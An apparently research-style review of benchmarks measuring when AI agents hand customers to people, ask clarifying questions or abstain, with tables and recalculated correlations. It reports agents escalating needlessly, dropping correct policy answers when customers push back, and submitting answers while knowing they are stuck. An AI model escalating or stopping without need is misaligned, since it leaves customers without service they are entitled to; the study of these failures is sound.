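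Few τ-bench tasks call for a transfer. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) identifies 8 among the 165, or about 5%. An agent that transferred only those eight customers would have the same hand-over rate as one that transferred eight others and so handled 16 cases wrongly. The simulated customers also add noise. In the conversations Barres and colleagues checked by hand, the customer made an error serious enough to prevent success in 13% of airline, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom cases.

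### Handing over to escape a difficult customer

Shim and colleagues made τ-bench's customers harder to deal with. Some wandered off the subject, some sent fragments of sentences, and some asked for services the agent couldn't provide. Others became angry when the agent reported a failure or took too long, and stayed bitter for the rest of the conversation. The five models tested, which included GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 70B, transferred these customers to a person too often. The researchers left out the eight tasks for which a transfer was correct, because an agent could have passed those simply by giving up on an angry customer.

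Agents may have made some of the excess transfers because they were following their policy. Suppose a customer asks for a window seat and the booking tool has no option for seats. Shim and colleagues expect the agent to decline and carry on with the rest of the job. But under the general rule in the τ²-bench policies, the agent should transfer requests that its actions don't cover, and this request arguably qualifies. The rule doesn't justify transferring a customer who is merely impatient. An agent that applies the rule to a side request fails the main task, because the simulated customer ends the conversation when transferred.

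Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, used 483 sessions in which real people played the customers in τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks and GPT-5.2 was the support agent. The agent succeeded in 61% of them. A language model labelled the main cause of each failure in these sessions and in others with simulated customers. It used categories that a researcher had refined over three batches of 100 cases. One category, "unnecessary escalation", mainly covers cases where the agent transferred a customer to a person but could have completed or refused the request itself.

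In their example, a customer wants a price difference refunded to a gift card instead of PayPal. The agent correctly explains that it has already submitted the exchange and can't change the refund method. The customer replies that this isn't fair and asks again, and the agent transfers them. The customer's objection contains no new fact that could make the agent less sure of the policy. The agent never grants the refund, but it stops defending a correct answer. *XYEval* (2026) includes a similar case with an aggressive airline customer.

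A transfer can also follow from an earlier mistake. Another customer wanted to change both an item and the delivery address on a pending order. The agent changed the item first, which locked the order, and then transferred the customer because it could no longer change the address. The label for this failure is "premature action", but a simple count of transfers would not distinguish it from the gift card case.

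We can't rank models from these sessions, because GPT-5.2 was the only agent, but the results raise doubts about rankings based on simulated customers. When a plain simulator replaced the people, GPT-5.2's success rate ranged from 40% to 70% depending on which model played the customer. Kantharuban and Mueller also found that simulators distorted the mix of failures, including the share of unnecessary escalations.

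### Holding on to a case that belongs with a person

The opposite failure, keeping a case that the policy says to transfer to a person, can be just as hard to see in the scores. If an agent refuses to cancel a partly flown trip and doesn't transfer the customer, the database stays unchanged, as it would after a correct transfer. A scorer that checks only the database would accept both outcomes, even though only the transferred customer gets help.

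Detecting needless or missed hand-overs requires a separate judgment of whether a hand-over was warranted. *SCOPE* provides one for 371 support dialogues. Under its rule, the agent should escalate once a customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, even in different words. A message that adds a new question or constraint doesn't count. A dialogue is labeled "true" if the agent's last reply follows this rule, and "false" if it escalates needlessly or fails to escalate when required.

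The models in this test read finished dialogues and judged the agent instead of deciding whether to escalate. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human label 56% of the time when given the written policy and told to return only a label. With extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78% and GPT-5.5 reached 89%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 72% with the written policy and 91% with a program that broke the policy into small yes-or-no questions. Judging a conversation is a different task from handling one, but these errors suggest another reason why hand-over rates differ. An agent that loses track of how often a customer has raised a problem will break the rule even if it is willing to involve a person.

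*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports results for an agent that talks to customers and routes them to the right help. Its precision and recall for hand-overs were both above 90%, meaning that fewer than one in ten of its hand-overs were needless and it missed fewer than one in ten of those that were needed. Researchers should report needless and missed hand-overs separately like this, but these figures describe one purpose-built system with its own routing and safety checks. To compare models, researchers would need both figures for each model on the same cases, with the same policy.

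### Who started the hand-overs at Alibaba

The best evidence on what happens to customers comes from a field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, analysed in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). For 17 days in August 2024, 302 randomly chosen customer-service workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, while handling all other chats themselves. Another 345 handled everything without the agent. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which only 5.8% were standard enough for the agent.

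A separate monitoring program watched the agent's chats and called in the supervisor when it detected a request beyond the agent's abilities or signs of frustration in the customer. Supervisors could also take over on their own initiative. Of the 11,069 chats the agent handled, the program escalated 53% and supervisors took over 12%, for a total of 65%. The paper describes no escalation that the agent itself started, so this total doesn't measure how often the agent asked for help.

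On standard requests, introducing the agent shortened chats by 16.8% and lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. It had no clear effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within seven days. The researchers then matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start:

| How a person became involved | Share of the agent's chats | Chat length | Repeat contact | Rating |
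|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program detected a technical limit | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Program detected frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| No hand-over | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(Repeat contact is in percentage points, and the evidence for the 3.2-point fall is weak.)

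Workers could rescue the technical cases, though it took them longer. They did much worse with frustrated customers, replying more slowly, writing fewer messages and making less effort to find a solution. Wang and colleagues attribute this largely to timing, because the program tended to detect frustration late, whereas supervisors usually stepped in before customers became frustrated.

That explanation is plausible, but the figures for each kind of hand-over are weaker evidence than the overall effects, because Alibaba randomized the workers, not the hand-overs. A customer who lost patience with the agent was matched with one who was similar on paper but may never have become frustrated with a human worker. The drop of 0.93 points therefore includes the damage the agent did before anyone took over. Supervisors may also have chosen chats that looked easier to save. The experiment doesn't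 show what would have happened if the agent had kept the same customers.

Still, the results make it harder to say which hand-overs are needless. The τ²-bench policies don't allow a transfer just because a customer is annoyed. A company with Alibaba's results might reasonably allow it, and the agent that transferred the gift card customer would then be following the rules.

### A live agent that could choose

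At each turn, the agent that Stoianov and colleagues built for the referral programme decides for itself whether to answer, ask a clarifying question, hand over to a person or exit the conversation. The researchers first tested several versions on 500 past conversations that an older bot had failed to handle, then compared them in conversations with live customers. Three versions used the same base model, Qwen3.6-27B, with different training.

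| Agent | Answered in the offline test | Live conversations closed without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained to imitate GPT-5.5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 71% | 85% |
| Qwen, also rewarded for matching operators' templates | 78% | 79% |
| Qwen, final version | 89% | 84% |

Training alone raised the share of offline cases that the same base model answered from 60% to 89%. Within this one company's support desk, how often an agent answered offline cases did not predict how often a person had to step in. The rank correlation between the two is zero, although four agents are too few to say much about the general relationship. The offline cases were also unusually hard, and the agents that didn't answer may have asked a question instead of handing over.

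In a larger trial, the final version of the agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a person, compared with 63.3% for the older bot. It was probably resolving more cases, rather than just keeping customers it should have handed over. The share of customers who made contact again within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, and expert reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of the conversations they checked. However, some customers may have given up without coming back.

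### What can be compared with coding and research

Clarifying questions about what the customer wants are the closest match to the questions in coding and research tests. In one of Kantharuban and Mueller's sessions, a customer asked for blue earbuds at the same price or less. Several pairs qualified, but GPT-5.2 offered only one, and the customer accepted the wrong pair. This resembles a coding agent guessing at an ambiguous instruction. In another session, the agent kept asking for a passenger's date of birth that was already in the customer's saved records, much like a coding agent asking for a detail it could have found in the files. Researchers could score both kinds of error with the precision and recall that Trinh and colleagues use, as long as they exclude identity checks and required confirmations.

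A support agent's transfers are not directly comparable to a coding agent's questions, because a coding agent gets an answer and continues, whereas a support agent that transfers a customer is finished with the case. More importantly, the support policy already specifies when to transfer. To measure a model's own tendency to transfer, a test would have to include cases the policy doesn't cover, or replace the rule with an instruction to use judgment, and keep everything else the same.

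## The same models compared across domains

The studies of coding, research and customer support used different models, instructions and ways for the model to reach a person, so their results can't show whether a model behaves consistently across these domains. Three benchmarks allow a better comparison because each tested the same models on several kinds of task. HIL-BENCH covers software and databases; LHAW covers software, office work and general tool use; and AGENTABSTAIN covers eight reasons for an agent to stop. None of them reports separate results for customer support.

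### Software repairs and database queries

Trinh and colleagues ran four models on HIL-BENCH's 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. When given all the necessary information, the models solved 67% to 85% of the software tasks and 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to work out for themselves what to ask, they solved 1% to 9% of the software tasks and 5% to 39% of the database tasks. The table lists the software figure first.

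| Model | Questions per task | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.5 / 1.0 | 23.5% / 14.0% | 56.5% / 55.3% | 33.2% / 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.8 / 1.7 | 27.0% / 22.7% | 52.3% / 54.3% | 35.6% / 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.7 / 6.6 | 36.2% / 59.2% | 47.5% / 35.6% | 41.1% / 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 / 4.5 | 34.6% / 61.2% | 26.3% / 54.3% | 29.9% / 57.5% |

The two GPT models behaved similarly in both domains. They asked few questions, of which a little over half were relevant, and left at least 73% of the blockers unresolved. Gemini asked more than twice as many questions about databases as about software.

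Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to ask questions carried over between domains, but its judgment about what to ask did not. It asked almost the same number of questions in both, and about half of its database questions were relevant, compared with only about a quarter of its software questions. It had the highest Ask-F1 of the four models on databases and the lowest on software.

The mix of blockers explains only part of the gap between Opus's recall of 61% on the database tasks and 35% on the software tasks. Contradictions are more common in the software tasks, and Opus may be bad at noticing them. But even if it missed every contradiction and resolved other blockers at the same rate in both domains, its recall on software would be 49%.

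### Is poor help-seeking a property of the model?

Trinh and colleagues conclude that poor help-seeking is "a model-level flaw, not task-specific". Their main evidence is how the models failed. They had Claude Sonnet 4 classify more than 3,600 failed runs by whether the problem was the agent's tool use, its reasoning or its pursuit of the right goal.

On database tasks, mistaken beliefs accounted for 76% to 89% of the GPT models' reasoning failures, compared with 41% to 57% for Claude and Gemini. Claude tended to explore at length without taking the crucial step, such as running the query. When it had no way to ask for help, this accounted for 82.5% of its tool failures. In 45% of the cases where Claude lost sight of the goal, it recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

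The GPT pattern is better supported. It rests on nearly 100 reasoning failures for each model, both with and without the tool for asking questions, and it hardly changed when the tool was available. The 45% for Claude is 9 runs out of 20. The other models' shares were 18% to 20% without the tool. When the tool was available, which is the condition that matters most for help-seeking, their shares were 29% to 35% and Claude's was 40%, so Claude was not very different from the rest.

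The models' failures also become more alike on software tasks, as Trinh and colleagues acknowledge. The share of GPT-5.4's tool failures that came from not making the crucial tool call was 33 percentage points higher on software than on databases. Claude sometimes remarked that a database task was impossible, but the researchers found no software run in which any model did so. They describe Gemini as "domain-sensitive" because being able to ask helped it finish what it started on databases but not on software, which makes it weak evidence for a tendency that holds across domains.

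*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, puts more weight on the harness. It tested commercial coding agents on the benchmark and describes knowing when to ask as "no longer a model-only capability". In the original harness, GPT models tended to ask early, while Claude models explored first. But GPT-5.5 also explored first when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the GPT models' tendency to ask early depended partly on the harness.

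### Whether the order of the models holds

Trinh and colleagues also report results by domain for six more models. Again, software comes first.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% / 52% | 43% / 69% | 48% / 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35% / 63% | 27% / 43% | 31% / 51% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27% / 55% | 30% / 21% | 29% / 31% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14% / 43% | 55% / 65% | 22% / 52% |
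| Grok 4.20 | 35% / 22% | 17% / 22% | 23% / 22% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2% / 22% | 36% / 41% | 3% / 28% |

The paper doesn't report how well the ranking of models on software matches the ranking on databases. The rank correlations below are new calculations from its results.

| Measure | Four models | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per task | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Recall | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Precision | 0.6 | 0.55 |
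| Ask-F1 | −0.2 | 0.35 |

(For the six additional models, the number of questions is an estimate: recall times the average number of blockers, divided by precision. This formula reproduces the published counts for the first four models almost exactly.)

None of these correlations is statistically reliable, because there are so few models. With ten models, every correlation is positive, and the models' ranking is more consistent across domains for how much they ask than for Ask-F1. With four models, the Ask-F1 ranking seemed to reverse because Opus 4.6 fell from first to last, but the larger group suggests a weak positive relationship.

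The small number of models is a bigger problem here than noise in their scores. Each recall figure is based on more than 500 blockers, so a shift as large as Opus 4.6's 27 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the models do behave differently in the two domains.

The level of recall doesn't carry over well between the domains, differing by 18 points on average. Six models found a larger share of the blockers on databases, as one would expect if gaps are easier to recognize there, but Grok and all three GPT models did better on software. GPT-5.5 had the smallest difference of the ten models, at three points.

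Differences between models account for 63% of the variation in recall, the domain for 13%, and differences in how models react to the change of domain for 24%. The 63% overstates how consistent the differences between models are across domains. With only two domains, entirely random figures would attribute about 47% of the variation to the model, because an average of two numbers still contains a lot of chance variation.

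Newer models do much better on the benchmark, but the public leaderboard that Trinh and colleagues maintain gives only one combined score for each. The leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, scores 79.67%, which looks like a pass rate, since it equals 239 of the 300 tasks. If so, the model must have solved at least 89 of the 150 tasks in its weaker domain, or 59%. An agent can rarely pass a task without resolving every blocker, so the best current models probably ask well in both domains. Whether their ranking is the same in both remains unknown. (Opus 4.6 scores 38% on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper, so the setup may also have changed.)

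### Tool use, office work and software

Scale AI tested five models in LHAW, removing one or two details from each task. The general tool-use tasks involve looking things up and acting through many outside services. The office tasks take place in a simulated company, and the software tasks, like HIL-BENCH's, come from SWE-Bench Pro. Each table cell gives the ask rate, then the gain per question, which is the percentage-point rise in the success rate when the agent could ask, divided by the number of questions it asked.

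| Model | General tool use | Office work | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% / 0.07 | 87% / 0.04 | 81% / 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% / 0.17 | 79% / 0.04 | 11% / 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% / 0.15 | 48% / 0.08 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% / 0.16 | 18% / 0.24 | 12% / 0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% / 0.15 | 32% / 0.10 | 0% / 0.00 |

GPT-5.2 asked most often in all three domains. The rank correlation of ask rates, also calculated for this report, is 0.87 between tool use and office work, 0.8 between tool use and software, and 0.4 between office work and software. The last two are based on four models. These figures suggest that the models' order partly carries over between domains, even though the rates change a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, asked in 79% of runs on office work but 11% on software.

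Some of the published ask rates are uncertain. Scale AI reports GPT-5.2's rate in office work as 87%, but as 73% in a separate comparison of prompts, although the success rates are identical. The lower figure would place GPT-5.2 just behind Sonnet 4.5 and reduce the correlation with tool use from 0.87 to 0.72. Sonnet 4.5's published rate in tool use is 73%, but the count of runs in which it asked something implies 56%. Using 56% would not change the broad order.

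Earlier evidence is consistent with that order. In Gulati and colleagues' office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came next and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the higher figure for GPT-5.2 is right, the three models also rank in this order in all three LHAW environments. Four independent results would be unlikely to match by chance, but the three LHAW results come from one study that encouraged asking.

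Part of the drop on software was reasonable, because fewer of those tasks required a question. Scale AI ran agents on each altered task and called the missing detail critical if they always failed without it. Such tasks make up 50% of the tool-use set and 47% of the office set, but only 31% of the software set. Yet Sonnet 4.5 cut back too far. On the critical software tasks, it succeeded 45% of the time without the option to ask and 48% with it, compared with 96% when it had the complete instructions. GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 71%, almost as high as its 72% with complete instructions. (Its 0% is probably built in, since Scale AI seems to have used GPT-5.2's own failures to decide which software tasks were critical.)

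A model's gain per question isn't consistent across environments. GPT-5.2 had the lowest gain on tool use, tied for the lowest in office work, and had the highest on software. Gemini 3 Pro's 0.24 in office work is the highest figure in the table, but it comes from an increase of 4.8 points, or about four tasks out of 85. The measure also favours models that rarely ask, if their few questions happen to help.

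### Why GPT-5.2 asks often and later GPT models seem not to

In LHAW, GPT-5.2 asks for help more than any other model tested, while in HIL-BENCH, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 ask less than Claude and Gemini. A change in the models could be responsible, but differences between the tests explain much of the contrast.

LHAW's instructions warned the agent that the task might be missing critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers, and told it to use the tool to get any missing details. But HIL-BENCH invited the agent to ask only about what it couldn't resolve by itself. An agent that believes it has resolved everything has no reason to ask, and mistaken beliefs were the most common fault in the GPT models' reasoning.

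GPT models also seem to respond strongly to instructions to ask questions. In their follow-up, Trinh and colleagues told Codex, running GPT-5.5, that it must ask and would fail otherwise, and that it could not infer answers from the code. It went from asking 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7, and from solving 7% of tasks to 53%. Similar instructions added only 0.9 questions per attempt in Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, which solved 12% of tasks. If GPT-5.2 responds as strongly, LHAW's warning would have affected it more than the Claude models.

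The two benchmarks also count different things. An ask rate treats a run with one question the same as a run with five. Multiplying GPT-5.2's ask rate in LHAW by its average number of questions gives about 1.7 questions per run in tool use, 1.6 in office work and 1.0 on software. In HIL-BENCH, GPT-5.4 asked 1.8 and 1.7 questions per task, and GPT-5.3-Codex asked 1.5 and 1.0. By this measure, the GPT models asked about as many questions in both benchmarks. One or two questions are enough when one or two details are missing, as in LHAW, but not when a task has three to five blockers. The models they are compared with differed more between benchmarks. None of the others in LHAW averaged even one question per run, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged more than four per task in HIL-BENCH.

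How the models phrase their questions may also affect the results. An automatic judge found problems of wording or form in 97% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked something, usually because the model had combined several questions into one. LHAW's simulated user in the tool-use tasks would answer as many parts as it could, but HIL-BENCH resolves at most one blocker per question, so combining questions would lower a model's recall there even if it asked readily. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has published the equivalent figure for GPT-5.4.

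The GPT models' tendency to ask little can change between versions. Under the same instructions, GPT-5.5 resolved about half the blockers in each of HIL-BENCH's two domains, roughly twice as many as GPT-5.4.

### Eight reasons to stop

AGENTABSTAIN tests more models under more conditions, but the conditions are reasons to stop rather than kinds of work. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on eight of these conditions, which they call triggers. An agent can detect five of them before it starts: a missing detail, an ambiguous request, conflicting instructions, a high-stakes action, and the lack of a suitable tool. The other three appear only during the work, when a tool fails, two sources disagree, or a new risk emerges.

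The table gives conditioned abstention rates in percent, which count only the pairs whose complete version the model could do.

| Model | Missing detail | Ambiguous request | Conflicting instructions | High stakes | No suitable tool | Tool failure | Conflicting evidence | New risk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73 | 58 | 76 | 78 | 100 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 77.6 |
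| GPT-5 | 61 | 55 | 48 | 74 | 86 | 100 | 38 | 71 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 35 | 65 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 89 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68 | 38 | 42 | 66 | 100 | 87 | 32 | 92 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 67 | 24 | 61 | 88 | 96 | 30 | 80 | 64.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 55 | 42 | 70 | 90 | 57 | 40 | 77 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 37 | 43 | 51 | 78 | 93 | 34 | 71 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 47 | 29 | 69 | 68 | 100 | 28 | 71 | 59.2 |
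| GLM-5 | 60 | 64 | 26 | 68 | 89 | 57 | 35 | 73 | 59.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65 | 46 | 39 | 36 | 82 | 89 | 44 | 67 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 63 | 44 | 31 | 51 | 46 | 96 | 22 | 73 | 53.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72 | 53 | 26 | 58 | 75 | 56 | 17 | 69 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 67 | 59 | 37 | 39 | 86 | 31 | 28 | 55 | 50.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 61 | 49 | 38 | 37 | 76 | 70 | 17 | 49 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37 | 32 | 27 | 26 | 52 | 68 | 27 | 78 | 43.4 |
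| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56 | 50 | 22 | 10 | 57 | 46 | 35 | 62 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 22 | 16 | 35 | 48 | 81 | 22 | 52 | 40.9 |

Most models stop readily when they lack a suitable tool but seldom when two sources disagree. Some models stand out for how much their results differ between domains. GPT-5.4 was the best model at holding back on ambiguous requests but the third worst on conflicting instructions. DeepSeek V4 Pro held back on half of the ambiguous requests but only a tenth of the high-stakes actions.

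Liu and colleagues also found that being able to do a task and knowing when to stop are nearly independent. For each model, they correlated success on the complete version of a task with holding back correctly on the altered version. The average correlation was −0.10, so a model that could do the task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop when it should. Open-weight models completed about as many tasks as closed ones (81.2% against 79.6%) but held back correctly less often (53.1% against 62.4%). Newer models within a family didn't always improve in both respects. Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at stopping.

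### How much of this restraint belongs to the model

The table also makes it possible to estimate how far a model's restraint carries over from one trigger to another. The raw sums of squares give 19% of the variation to the model, 56% to the trigger and 26% to everything else. But some of the model's 19% is chance variation that its eight results didn't average out. Removing it gives these estimates, which are a new calculation and don't appear in the paper:

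| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 15% |
| Kind of trigger | 57% |
| Interaction and noise | 29% |

The kind of trigger matters nearly four times as much as the model, but it doesn't affect how the models rank against each other. The expected correlation between any two triggers therefore depends only on the model's share (14.5) and the remainder (28.9), and is 14.5 ÷ (14.5 + 28.9), or 0.33. A model that is more restrained than others when a tool fails is only slightly more likely to be so when instructions conflict.

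Averaging over triggers makes a model's general tendency much easier to see, because its quirks on individual triggers partly cancel out. The reliability of the eight-trigger average is 14.5 ÷ (14.5 + 28.9/8), or 0.80, so the ranking in the last column would probably look similar if someone repeated the test with eight other triggers of the same sort. Models seem to have a general level of restraint, but testing a single trigger is a poor way to measure it.

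The correlation of 0.33 between triggers may be too low. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model, and each cell in the table has only about 26 pairs. With so few pairs, chance could account for up to about half of the 29%, in which case the true correlation could be as high as 0.5.

Three of the triggers closely match HIL-BENCH's three kinds of blocker. Across the 17 models, the correlation between abstention rates is 0.57 for missing details and conflicting instructions, 0.34 for missing details and ambiguous requests, and 0.07 for ambiguous requests and conflicting instructions. How often a model abstains on ambiguous requests therefore seems almost unrelated to how often it abstains on conflicting instructions. If two domains contain different mixes of these gaps, the models' ranking could change as well as their scores.

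Each trigger mixes tasks from many kinds of work, so a correlation of 0.33 between triggers doesn't predict the correlation between domains such as coding and customer support. That correlation could be higher if the two domains contained the same mix of gaps, or lower if the kind of work also made a difference. Some of the 15% may be due to the harness, because Liu and colleagues ran the Claude, Gemini and most of the GPT models in their developers' own software and the rest in a shared harness. When they swapped harnesses for four models, the difference in restraint between open and closed models remained.

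Five models appear in both HIL-BENCH and AGENTABSTAIN, so their rankings can be roughly compared across two quite different tests. By combined recall in HIL-BENCH, the order is GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M2.5. By average restraint in AGENTABSTAIN, the order is the same except that GPT-5.5 drops from first to fourth, which gives a rank correlation of 0.4. Using only the three matching triggers leaves the order unchanged. GPT-5.5 may drop because asking a question ends the run in AGENTABSTAIN but not in HIL-BENCH. It also ran in a different harness in each test, so the published results can't show whether the model, the harness or the kind of task made the difference.

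## How prompts, costs and tools change how often a model asks

GPT-5.5 asked an average of half a question per attempt when Trinh and colleagues ran it on HIL-BENCH tasks in an unmodified copy of Codex. Its scores in the benchmark's original harness imply about 3 questions per database task and 4.5 per software task. An ask rate that depends this heavily on the surrounding software predicts little about a new deployment. A ranking of models by ask rate could still be useful if changing the prompt, cost or tool moves all their rates in the same direction without changing their order.

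### Telling the agent how busy the user is

Scale AI ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times on each of LHAW's 100 general tool-use tasks, under four versions of the instructions. All four warned that the task might be missing critical information. Three also described the user as either waiting in a live session to answer questions, working on other things but available, or too busy for anything except questions that would prevent a factual failure. When the agent couldn't ask, its progress, meaning the average share of a task's checkpoints it completed, was 39.3%.

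| Note about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 64.9% |
| Working but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| No note | 186 | 62.6% |
| Very busy | 124 | 56.0% |

The agent asked more than twice as many questions when the note described a waiting user as when it described a very busy one. The extra questions became less useful as their number grew. Compared with the busy-user note, having no note led to 62 more questions and 6.6 more points of progress. The waiting-user note led to another 80 questions but only 2.3 more points. The agent also took some account of what each task needed, averaging 0.99 questions per run on critical tasks with the waiting user, and 0.22 with the busy user on tasks that agents could reliably solve without the missing detail.

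This experiment changed only the agent's instructions. The notes said fairly directly when to ask, and the one about the waiting user ended with "Do not guess." The results therefore measure obedience to instructions about asking at least as much as concern for the user's time.

A similar request had a smaller effect in customer service. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on support tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company, and on a separate shopping task. The simulated customers revealed details only when asked. Each optional question added a penalty of one unit, plus up to two more if it was hard to read or not worth asking, while questions required by company policy carried no penalty. Telling the models to ask sparingly and concisely reduced the average penalty by 16%. A software-enforced limit of three questions reduced it by 36%.

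On the shopping task, however, the three-question limit raised the cost by 10% on average, with increases for six of the eight models. The limit itself can only block questions, so the increase must have come from mentioning it in the prompt. Some models may have treated "up to three" as a suggestion to ask questions.

The cost of unrestricted questions also depended on how the simulated customers behaved. It fell by 47% for GPT-6 Astra and 24% for GPT-4.1 when the customers were given the benchmarks' original instructions.

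### Stating what a mistake costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried adding a sentence to their standard prompt saying that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% accuracy the best threshold. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when its accuracy was below 75% and acted when it was above. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering.

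| Setting | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change did much alone, but together they added 16.8 points. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate, but it also escalated less and so acted too often. For GPT-5-mini, the separate gains add up to 19.6 points, close to the 22.4 points from both together. OpenAI doesn't let users switch off this model's reasoning completely, so even at the lowest setting it may have reasoned enough to use the information about costs. (The runs with more reasoning used a fifth as many cases, so those figures are less precise.)

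A sentence stating the costs changed many of Qwen's decisions when reasoning was on. A company that tested it only with reasoning off could easily conclude that the model's threshold was fixed. The table doesn't show how much the escalation rate changed, because a model can make more correct decisions by escalating either more or less. Both models started with thresholds well below 75%, so most of the improvement probably came from escalating more.

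### Planning before acting

Scale AI also compared four ways of organizing GPT-5.2's work on LHAW's office tasks. In CodeAct, the agent acts by writing and running code. In ReAct, it alternates written reasoning with actions. In Reflexion, it acts and then reviews its own work, and in Plan & Execute, it writes a plan first. The last column below is the overall ask rate multiplied by the average number of questions in runs where the agent asked.

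| Strategy | Ask rate, all tasks | Critical tasks | Tasks solvable without the detail | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAct | 73% | 74% | 58% | 1.3 |
| ReAct | 69% | 68% | 61% | 1.3 |
| Reflexion | 68% | 68% | 55% | 1.4 |
| Plan & Execute | 80% | 77% | 88% | 2.0 |

Planning made the agent ask more often, but not better at judging when to ask. The largest increase was on tasks where the agent didn't need the answer, although there were only 15 of those. When the agent could ask, its success rate was between 37% and 40% with every strategy.

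The strategies' overall ask rates differ by only 12 points. Scale AI's two published figures for GPT-5.2 with CodeAct differ by more than that, so the differences between strategies may not be real.

Ask rates differ much more between studies. Gulati and colleagues took their office tasks from the same simulated company as LHAW, but their ask rates were 35 points lower for GPT-5.2 and 56 points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of this gap may come from LHAW's explicit warning about missing information or from the choice of tasks. In runs where a model did ask, the number of questions differed far less between the studies. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.7 questions in one and 1.8 in the other, and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.0 and 1.2.

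### Question tools and reminders

In HiL-Dynamics, Trinh and colleagues ran four agent kits on HIL-BENCH tasks: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenCode with GLM-5.1. The first three have built-in tools for asking the user questions. OpenCode has none, so the researchers gave it a custom one modelled on the benchmark's own.

All four agents asked few questions under their default instructions. Some of the kits strongly discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code. In those cases, a low rate of asking reflects a product decision rather than the model's own tendency.

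The researchers then added a written guide on when and how to ask, reinforced it in the system prompt, and gave the first three kits the custom tool alongside their own. All four agents asked much more often, and those with both tools used the custom one far more effectively. Because the researchers made these changes together, the results don't show how much the custom tool contributed by itself.

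Trinh and colleagues also tried different wordings of the guide, which originally let an agent skip a question if it could find the answer in the code. A stricter version told agents not to rely on answers in the code, even implicit ones. This raised Claude Code's success rate by about a fifth but didn't improve Codex's. Codex responded far more to being told that it must ask or fail. Some instructions that helped one agent made another worse. With the best wording for each agent, Claude Code still solved only 15% of tasks, compared with 53% for Codex.

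The stricter rule suits HIL-BENCH because the missing facts were deliberately kept out of the code. In an ordinary project, the code contains many such facts, so the same rule would produce many needless questions. Because each kit ran a different model, the comparison can't show whether Claude Code's weaker response to the instruction to ask comes from Opus or from the kit.

### Moving a model to another harness

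Liu and colleagues came closer to separating the two by running four models through AGENTABSTAIN again in a different harness. They moved Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 from their developers' kits to OpenClaw, and Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 from OpenClaw to OpenAI's kit. Each cell shows the result before and after the move.

| Model | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.1% → 69.5% | 79.0% → 92.2% |
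| GLM-5 | 82.2% → 83.4% | 62.1% → 60.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.3% → 86.8% | 61.2% → 58.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.2% → 81.3% | 52.1% → 58.1% |

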